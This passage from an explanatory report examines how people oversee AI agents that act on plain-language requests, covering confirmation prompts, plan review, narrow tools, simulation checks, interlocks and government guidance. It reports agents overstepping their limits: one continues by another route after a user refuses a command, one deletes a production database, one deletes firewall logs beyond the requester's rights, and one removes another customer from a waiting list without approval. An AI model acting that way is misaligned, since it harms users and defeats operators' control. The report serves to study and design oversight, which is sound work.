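People who set their own rules mostly chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never", then said yes when asked. Yan recruited some of that group later, without random assignment, and the prompts they saw depended on their rules, so the 67 percent isn't strictly comparable. Eighteen prompts are also far fewer than a programmer may see in a day.

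With a prompt before every action, 88 percent of participants in this experiment let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Many travellers would welcome that call, so an approval wasn't necessarily a mistake. But 35 percent let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 21 percent let it announce publicly that they were travelling. The prompts described each action in plain language, so obscure commands can't explain these approvals.

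Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. Refusing one command doesn't reliably tell the agent which outcome the user wants to prevent.

### Plans, summaries and finished work

Anthropic says that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejected plans must reflect a preference for a different approach, so the figure shows that users engage with plans but doesn't measure how many errors they find.

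In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people could edit an agent's plans for everyday tasks. Their edits improved a plan that contained an error but lowered the quality of plans overall, especially those that were already perfect. On the high-risk tasks, where every initial plan had flaws, people were poor at judging how much to trust the plans. Asking an operator to correct a plan can therefore add errors as well as remove them.

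Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared ways of summarising an agent's work after it had finished. Twelve people judged whether the agent's answers were right. They identified 39 percent of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The formats were used with different tasks, so part of that gap may be due to difficulty. But people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this reasoning, even though a sensible sequence of steps can still contain an error such as a wrong price.

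The researchers then built a display around requirements and assumptions and tested it on another twelve people. The participants found errors faster than with the old display, but their accuracy barely improved, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also found that people were usually confident when they missed a defect. In its experiment, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes planted a defect. When the defective code passed the automatic checks, participants fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, even though the instructions had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that working developers likewise treated test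 results as a guarantee that code was correct.

Participants were more careful after a visible failure, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though these numbers are small and come from few people. They also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into the repair itself, but careful review clearly takes longer than clicking "yes".

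None of these experiments tested a display as simple as "50 now, 60 after". Someone reviewing a plan or a page of code has to work out what to look for, whereas an operator who wants a slower motor already knows. Showing before-and-after values should therefore prevent more errors than these results suggest, at least for single settings, but that needs testing.

### When the model asks first

A clarifying question, unlike a confirmation, requires the operator to supply information. An operator asked "Lower humidity to 45 percent or to 40?" can't answer by clicking "yes" out of reflex.

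Users seem to want more of these questions. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study asked for them, preferably grouped into one interruption. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants were happy to delegate routine steps but expected the agent to ask when it found several reasonable options. One participant wanted to hear the top three choices before deciding.

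Some agents already ask fairly often. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code pauses for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupt it, according to a summary of Anthropic's research posted by CFA UK. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), 35 percent of the agent's stops were to offer a choice between approaches. Neither figure shows whether the agent asked at the right moments. The models in Dutta and colleagues' database tests rarely asked, even though every question they received was ambiguous.

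Scoring rules can discourage models from asking questions. Hofmann and colleagues counted any request for confirmation as an error. Under that rule, a model facing two equally likely readings of an instruction scores half a point on average by guessing and nothing by asking. A developer who chooses or trains models by such a score will favour the ones that guess. Dutta and colleagues used a better rule, penalising only needless questions and wrong assumptions.

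There is little evidence on how long operators take to answer questions. People in Yan's study who approved every action spent 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. Choosing between two interpretations of an instruction probably takes longer, and an operator who has walked away may leave the question unanswered for an hour. Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes asking only on types of task where people comparing two models' answers have often rated them as tied. That would limit interruptions, but Gu hasn't tested it with users, and a tie can mean that both answers were good.

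### Responsibility and blame

One argument for confirmation is that somebody has to answer for the action. The operator may also know things that no sensor reports, such as a colleague's plan to start maintenance at noon. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise a flexible agent while it is working, because tests before release can't cover every sequence of actions it might take, and reviewing its output afterwards misses errors, some of them irreversible.

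Rare disasters strengthen the case for confirmation. At PocketOS, nobody had to confirm the deletion, and a prompt naming the production volume would at least have given somebody a chance to stop it. The form of the warning matters too. At DataTalks.Club, Grigorev cancelled one operation after seeing a long list of unexpected resources, but he did not stop `terraform destroy` when the warning was a single plausible sentence.

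The main objection to confirmation prompts is that a manager may mistake them for a strong safeguard and leave out a better one. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is for a dangerous command, each prompt takes eight seconds to answer, and operators catch 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. For every dangerous command they stopped, operators would spend about 16 hours answering prompts and would approve about six other dangerous commands.

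Confirmation can also shift blame to someone who had no way to see the error. An operator who approves "I'll reduce the motor speed by 10" has agreed to a reduction, even if the log records a tool call that does something else. The fair rule is to hold operators responsible for what they were shown and had time to read, and designers for the rest.

### Which actions justify a question?

A check is worth its time when

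*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *d* is the chance that the operator notices, *L* is the loss if the action runs, and *c* is the time the check takes. With the figures above, a yes-or-no prompt pays only if a wrong action would cost more than about 16 hours of work. If fatigue cuts *d* to 5 percent, the threshold rises to 44 hours. Every needless prompt that tires the operator therefore makes the necessary ones less useful.

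When a request has two equally likely readings, the operator knows which one is right, and answering a clarifying question takes 20 seconds, asking saves time on average if acting on the wrong reading would waste more than 40 seconds. The evidence supports asking about real ambiguity even when the stakes are modest, though a user who is only looking something up can often ask again.

Explicit approval makes most sense for actions that are rare, hard to undo and possible for the operator to judge, such as deleting a production database, sending money or starting a large batch. The confirmation prompt should name the target and show the values before and after. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends stating whether the user can recover from the action, and reserving stronger confirmation for when recovery is difficult or impossible. Anthropic prefers automatic checks but still advises people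 to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

When the main risk is choosing the wrong patient or database, Adelman and colleagues' trial supports requiring the operator to type an identifier rather than click once to confirm. Systems should not require this for every command, because people can learn to copy a name as automatically as they click.

An operator doesn't need to approve a temperature lookup or a small change that they can see and easily reverse. An emergency stop should never wait for approval. A confirmation prompt also can't replace an interlock, because an operator who can't see a technician behind the guard has no better basis for approving a command than the model had for proposing it.

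## Which designs keep plain language and restore exact control?

Designers can make it impossible to send some commands with the wrong sign, even if a tired operator approves them. The operator can still use ordinary words, but the design restricts which actions can follow from them. In the notation for exact control, *a* = *f*(*c*, *s*), nobody can make the model's part of *f* fully predictable. Designers can still shrink the set of actions *a* that the model can propose, and put fixed, readable software between the proposal and the machine.

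### Narrow tools and software arithmetic

The functions that a builder gives the model determine which mistakes it can make. A general function such as `write(identifier, value)` accepts any variable and any number. A narrower function might be `set_tank_temperature(tank, celsius)`, where `tank` must be 1, 2 or 3 and `celsius` must be between 20 and 95. Ordinary software rejects a call for tank 7 or for 950 degrees, and the argument name `celsius` specifies the temperature scale.

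Limits like these would have caught few of the errors in Hofmann and colleagues' tests, because most of the wrong calls contained plausible values. Redesigning the functions would probably help more. Most of the wrong actions involved the sign of a number, so a builder could replace the adjust function with two, `raise_by` and `lower_by`, which accept only positive amounts. The model would then have no minus sign to drop, and would make the same mistake only if it translated "reduce" as "raise". To stop repeated calls, each adjustment can include the number of the operator's request, so that software runs only the first call for each variable in that request. Both fixes are inferred from the list of errors and still need testing.

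A limit on each step may also fail to limit the total change. If the software allows reductions of up to 10 percent, ten in a row can take a tank from 80 °C to about 28 °C. To prevent this, the software has to limit the resulting value or the total change over a period. Surapani and colleagues name bounds on this kind of accumulation as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

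Leaving the arithmetic to software, as Hofmann and colleagues did, prevents calculation errors, but if the model passes the software 100 instead of 10, the result will still be wrong.

Longer tasks need a set of larger predefined steps. In a modular production system that Xia describes, a manager agent turns the user's request into a sequence of machine skills, and operator agents break each skill into calls that move robot arms and transport robots. If software accepts only skills from a fixed list, the model can still put them in a harmful order but can't create a new movement.

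### Turning a sentence into a formula

Some requests set a standing rule instead of a single value. Suppose an engineer types "After a stop, keep the motor off until the guard is shut." A before-and-after display can't show what that rule will do next week. A formal restatement can, at least to someone who reads the notation:

G(*stop* → (¬*motor* U *shut*)).

G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The formula requires that whenever somebody presses stop, the motor stays off until the guard is shut. This leaves two gaps. If the guard is already shut when somebody presses stop, the condition already holds, so the motor may keep running. The rule also lapses once the guard has shut, so the motor may run if somebody opens the guard again. The engineer probably wanted the simpler formula G(¬*shut* → ¬*motor*), which keeps the motor off whenever the guard is open.

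The English sentence had the same gaps, but few people would have spotted them there. Dijkstra saw that formal languages make such gaps easier to notice, and a language front end can recover this benefit by showing the formula before anything enforces it. nl2spec, a research tool from 2023, uses a language model to write such formulas and pairs each part with the phrase it came from, so the user can correct one part at a time.

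Many operators can't read temporal logic notation and would approve a faulty formula as readily as a faulty sentence. A diagram may suit them better. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangoz, 2025) uses finite state machines, which show the states a process may be in and the permitted moves between them. One agent proposes a route through the diagram from a fault to recovery, and another executes and checks each move in simulation. An engineer can read the route as a list of named states, but no notation helps when a correctly stated rule is itself a mistake.

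### Live checks and trial runs

The same instruction can be safe in one state and dangerous in another, so the software also has to check each proposed action against current readings. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and counterparts in four other countries, warns about systems that check permissions only at start-up. An attacker can later exploit an outdated permission, so it is safer to check again at every tool call.

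A rule check compares an action with conditions written in advance, but a trial run can catch a harmful combination that nobody listed. In a trial run, software copies the current readings into a simulation of the plant, often called a digital twin, applies the proposed action there and checks what happens. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), language models plan the recovery from a fault and choose the control actions. Separate simulation and validation agents test these proposals, and a reprompting agent handles those that need another attempt. The paper states that the model is not meant to replace simulation or safety validation. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025) explains that such caution is needed because language models often lack knowledge of the particular plant and can drive it into an unsafe state.

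The length of the simulation can decide its outcome. If a heater warms a tank from 60 °C by 2 degrees a minute and the safe limit is 95 °C, a ten-minute simulation ends at 80 °C and passes, but a twenty-minute one ends at 100 °C and fails. The simulation also starts from the plant's sensor readings, so a stuck sensor gives both the simulation and the rule check a false reading.

Databases can do something similar on the real data. Software opens a transaction, runs a deletion provisionally, counts the affected rows, and then either commits the change or rolls it back. An operator who expects to remove about 40 duplicates can set a limit of 50. The software will then cancel a deletion that affects 40,000 rows, but it will still commit one that removes the wrong 40 rows.

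### Schall's test of an advice-only design

In *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, Schall (2026) combined plant data, a language model and fixed checks in one architecture. The model works in a layer that can only observe the plant. It receives sensor readings, drawings and operating procedures, and proposes actions. Deterministic software verifies the proposals and handles execution, so the model's output never controls a valve directly.

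The verification software relies on the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, the engineering drawing that shows how pipes, valves and sensors connect. It treats the drawing as a network and makes four checks:

- The device named in the proposal exists.
- The control system can actuate it, which rules out an order to open a thermometer.
- The proposal is consistent with the device's fail state, the position it takes if power or air pressure is lost.
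- The effects on equipment downstream are acceptable.

A further list sets out forbidden actions for each scenario.

Schall tested the design on five simulated scenarios. Three came from the Tennessee Eastman process, a model of a chemical plant that control engineers have used as a common test since 1993. The other two involved a polymer reactor and a dryer. In one experiment, Schall ran the checks on 43 specially written proposals, and the checks caught every fault they were designed to cover. In another, Schall ran the language model 50 times, and the share of runs with an unsafe proposal ranged from 10 to 70 percent. The checks again caught every proposal that was structurally invalid or on the forbidden list.

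The perfect recall is unsurprising, because a rule against opening a certain valve will block every proposal to open it. Recall also ignores false alarms, so software that blocked every proposal would score the same. The more useful finding is how often the model went wrong even with the plant's documents in its input. A proposal that names a real valve, is consistent with the drawing and appears on no forbidden list can still be a bad idea, and Schall limits the claim to the covered failures. Ghafouri's rule-based checker for clinical orders similarly missed wrong codes.

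### Scoring the action, not the explanation

ADMITBench, a framework by Misra and colleagues, puts each recommendation through five gates. It covers some of what a drawing leaves out, such as whether the evidence is trustworthy and whether the model has the authority to act. The test is meant to be run before installation and does not guard a live plant.

A recommendation that passes every gate gets a score,

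*A* = 0.15*s*₁ + 0.15*s*₂ + 0.20*s*₃ + 0.30*s*₄ + 0.20*s*₅,

where the five parts rate, from 0 to 1, the evidence, the understanding of the hazard, the admissibility of the action, its physical consequences and its usefulness. The formula shows why the gates have to come first. Without them, an action that breaks the plant's procedures, with *s*₃ at 0, could score 0.80 if it were perfect in every other respect.

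In one case from the distillation column profile, the model has no authority to manipulate the plant and must escalate. It would fail if it proposed moving a valve, even if it had diagnosed the fault correctly and chosen the right valve. The plant profile also fixes how far ahead the consequence check extends, so a model can't pass by choosing a period that ends before the trouble starts.

None of the five gates uses a language model as a judge, so the same record always gets the same verdict. But engineers write the profiles, and Misra and colleagues warn that a missing procedure or an incorrect constraint can produce a misleading result. All the test cases are public, so a developer could tune a system to them. The team plans to build a Tennessee Eastman profile next, and will treat any required change to the common software as evidence against the claim that the method transfers between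 plants.

### Protections outside the front end

An interlock helps most when it shares nothing with the software it protects against. If it has its own sensor, logic and power switch, a fault in the front end can't disable it. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from a group of control system suppliers, describes the same idea in older equipment. Engineers of some very high-consequence systems could not fully verify their complex digital controllers, so they wrapped them in a simple logic device they could test completely. Misra and colleagues point to a related design called Simplex, in which an unverified controller runs only while a trusted module can keep the system safe or hand over to a verified fallback. These protections stop dangerous states but not safe, unwanted ones, such as a batch at the wrong temperature.

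Narrow credentials limit the damage when every other judgement is wrong. The Australian guidance gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and has broad permission to write files. An insider asks it to apply a patch and, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The insider has no right to delete logs, but the agent's own permissions allow it, so the agent does both. A credential limited to installing that patch would block the deletion regardless of how the request was worded.

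Surapani and colleagues set out the general principle that authority should only shrink as it passes from a person to an agent and on to other agents. They say the software should check whether each action falls within what the person delegated, not only whether the agent has a valid login. They cite a count of 177,436 agent tools published between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions instead of just fetching data. They also cite research showing that the servers behind such tools often run with broad access to the host computer. A credential limited to one task does not prevent the agent from doing that task badly.

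Undo limits the harm from errors that other checks miss. When a setting changes, the software should store the old value and restore it rather than reverse the command, because a 10% cut followed by a 10% increase doesn't return a setting to its original value. For a deletion, the system can hide the data immediately and erase it only after a delay.

The best 2026 evidence for delaying database deletions comes from PocketOS, which would have had two days to undo its agent's deletion if the agent had used Railway's dashboard instead of the API. But a delay works only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and the Claude Code user whose corrupted document reached the backups did not. Undo also can't recall data that an agent has sent to a stranger.

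In controlled testing on server commands, Anthropic's automatic check did far better than its human testers but still missed about one in nine of the planted commands, so credentials and undo have to handle those.

### Two requests through every layer

Suppose an operator types "Heat tank 2 to 90, we're behind." The tank is at 60 °C and 12 percent full, and a rule forbids heating a tank that is less than 30 percent full because the exposed heating element would burn out. Later, when the tank has been refilled and is at 45 °C, another operator types "Put tank 2 back to its usual temperature." The operator means 52 °C, the temperature for the recipe the plant switched to yesterday, but the model finds 60 °C in last week's log and proposes that.

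| Layer | "Heat tank 2 to 90" | "Back to its usual temperature" |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool, 20 to 95 °C | Passes | Passes |
| Display of values | "60 now, 90 after", as the operator asked | "45 now, 60 after", which the operator may or may not question |
| Task credential | Passes, since it covers tank 2 | Passes |
| Rule check on live state | Stops: the level is below 30 percent | Passes |
| Trial run | Not reached | Passes, since 60 °C is safe |
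| Independent interlock | Not reached | Never trips |
| Undo | Not needed | Restores the set point, but not the batch |

The rule check stops the first request, but the layers back each other up only where they depend on different evidence. If the level sensor had stuck at 50 percent, both the rule check and the trial run would have passed the request, and the controller would have started heating. A separate temperature switch on the element would then have cut the power.

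The second request gets through because every layer tests whether an action is allowed, and 60 °C is allowed. A designer could close this gap with a tool that accepts a recipe name and looks up the temperature. The model would then need the name of the current recipe, which it could request. But the designer has to foresee the misunderstanding, and operators can mean things the designer did not anticipate.

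In a similar real case, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*, an agent carrying out a user's task removed another customer from a waiting list. The removal achieved what the user had asked for, but the user hadn't explicitly approved it and the agent couldn't reverse it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the incident in August and advised people to limit agents to low-risk tasks and review what they do. A rule against changing other customers' bookings would have helped, but someone would have had to foresee the need for it.

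### What governments and the automation industry advise

CISA and its partners made the most direct official statement in their December 2025 guidance on operational technology, meaning systems that control physical equipment. They wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings. They place language models mainly on a company's business networks and expect older kinds of machine learning closer to the equipment. They also tell plants to consider first whether an established technology would work.

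For plants that go ahead, the guidance asks for much of what the layered designs provide:

- Test the system away from production first, then with realistic hardware, before any trial on the live plant.
- Set thresholds at which the plant goes back to conventional automation or manual control.
- Give the AI its own identity in the logs, distinct from any person or ordinary machine.
- Train staff to check the AI's output against other sensors, and to keep the skills they need to run the plant without it.

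The agencies warn that when AI acts on equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice. People are poor at catching errors in approval prompts, so the thresholds and fallbacks may matter more than the human in the loop. This advice is voluntary. The agencies' later guidance on agents is stricter in one respect, since it recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would exclude many changes to a running plant.

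The suppliers' briefing calls generative AI "not permissible for autonomous control in high-consequence control systems". A human, called the command broker, has to make the final decision. On the electricity grid, the suppliers would restrict AI that affects the balancing of supply and demand, and assess other uses case by case. The participants came from ABB, Honeywell, Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and other companies, and the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body, sponsored the briefing. It states that it is not an official ISA position, so it shows only what a group of leading suppliers could agree on in April 2025.

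The suppliers judge designs by whether they are deterministic, because a generative model can respond differently to the same input. That variability is a reasonable warning sign, but checking for it is an incomplete test, because a model with its randomness switched off could still drop the same minus sign every time. An operator needs to know in advance what the system will do, and can learn this better from a readable rule than from a repeatable model.

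Drug manufacturing is moving in a similar direction. An article in the magazine of ISPE, the pharmaceutical engineering society, proposes layers of risk control to guard against overreliance and invented answers when language models support production decisions. The proposal is not a binding standard.

### What each restriction costs

Each of these protections takes away something that made plain language attractive. An agent that writes its own scripts, like the one at the Advanced Light Source, can handle a request that nobody anticipated. With `set_tank_temperature`, an operator who types "make the mix a bit less sticky" gets help only if the model can turn that into a temperature for a listed tank. Somebody also has to update the rules and plant profiles whenever engineers replace a valve or change a recipe, or the software will block good commands and allow bad ones.

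Operators may accept less flexibility more readily than vendors expect. For *When Interfaces Adapt*, Öberg (2026) interviewed eight operators and reviewed earlier research on control room displays that AI rearranges to suit the situation. The resulting design principles favour limited, predictable changes over fully dynamic ones, so that operators keep their understanding of the process. The sample is small and Öberg studied displays, not commands, but the preference fits pilots' experience with automation that changed by itself.

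For someone who knows the control panel, a front end with twenty narrow functions adds little to a panel with twenty buttons. For others, the model still finds the right function when they don't know the right word. A plant can also leave language unrestricted for requests that only read data. Narrow functions can serve broad requests too. "Close every valve on line 3" can become thirty separate calls, each with its own check. The designer then has to decide what happens if the software denies one of them, because closing the other 29 valves could send the full pressure of the line through the one that stayed open.
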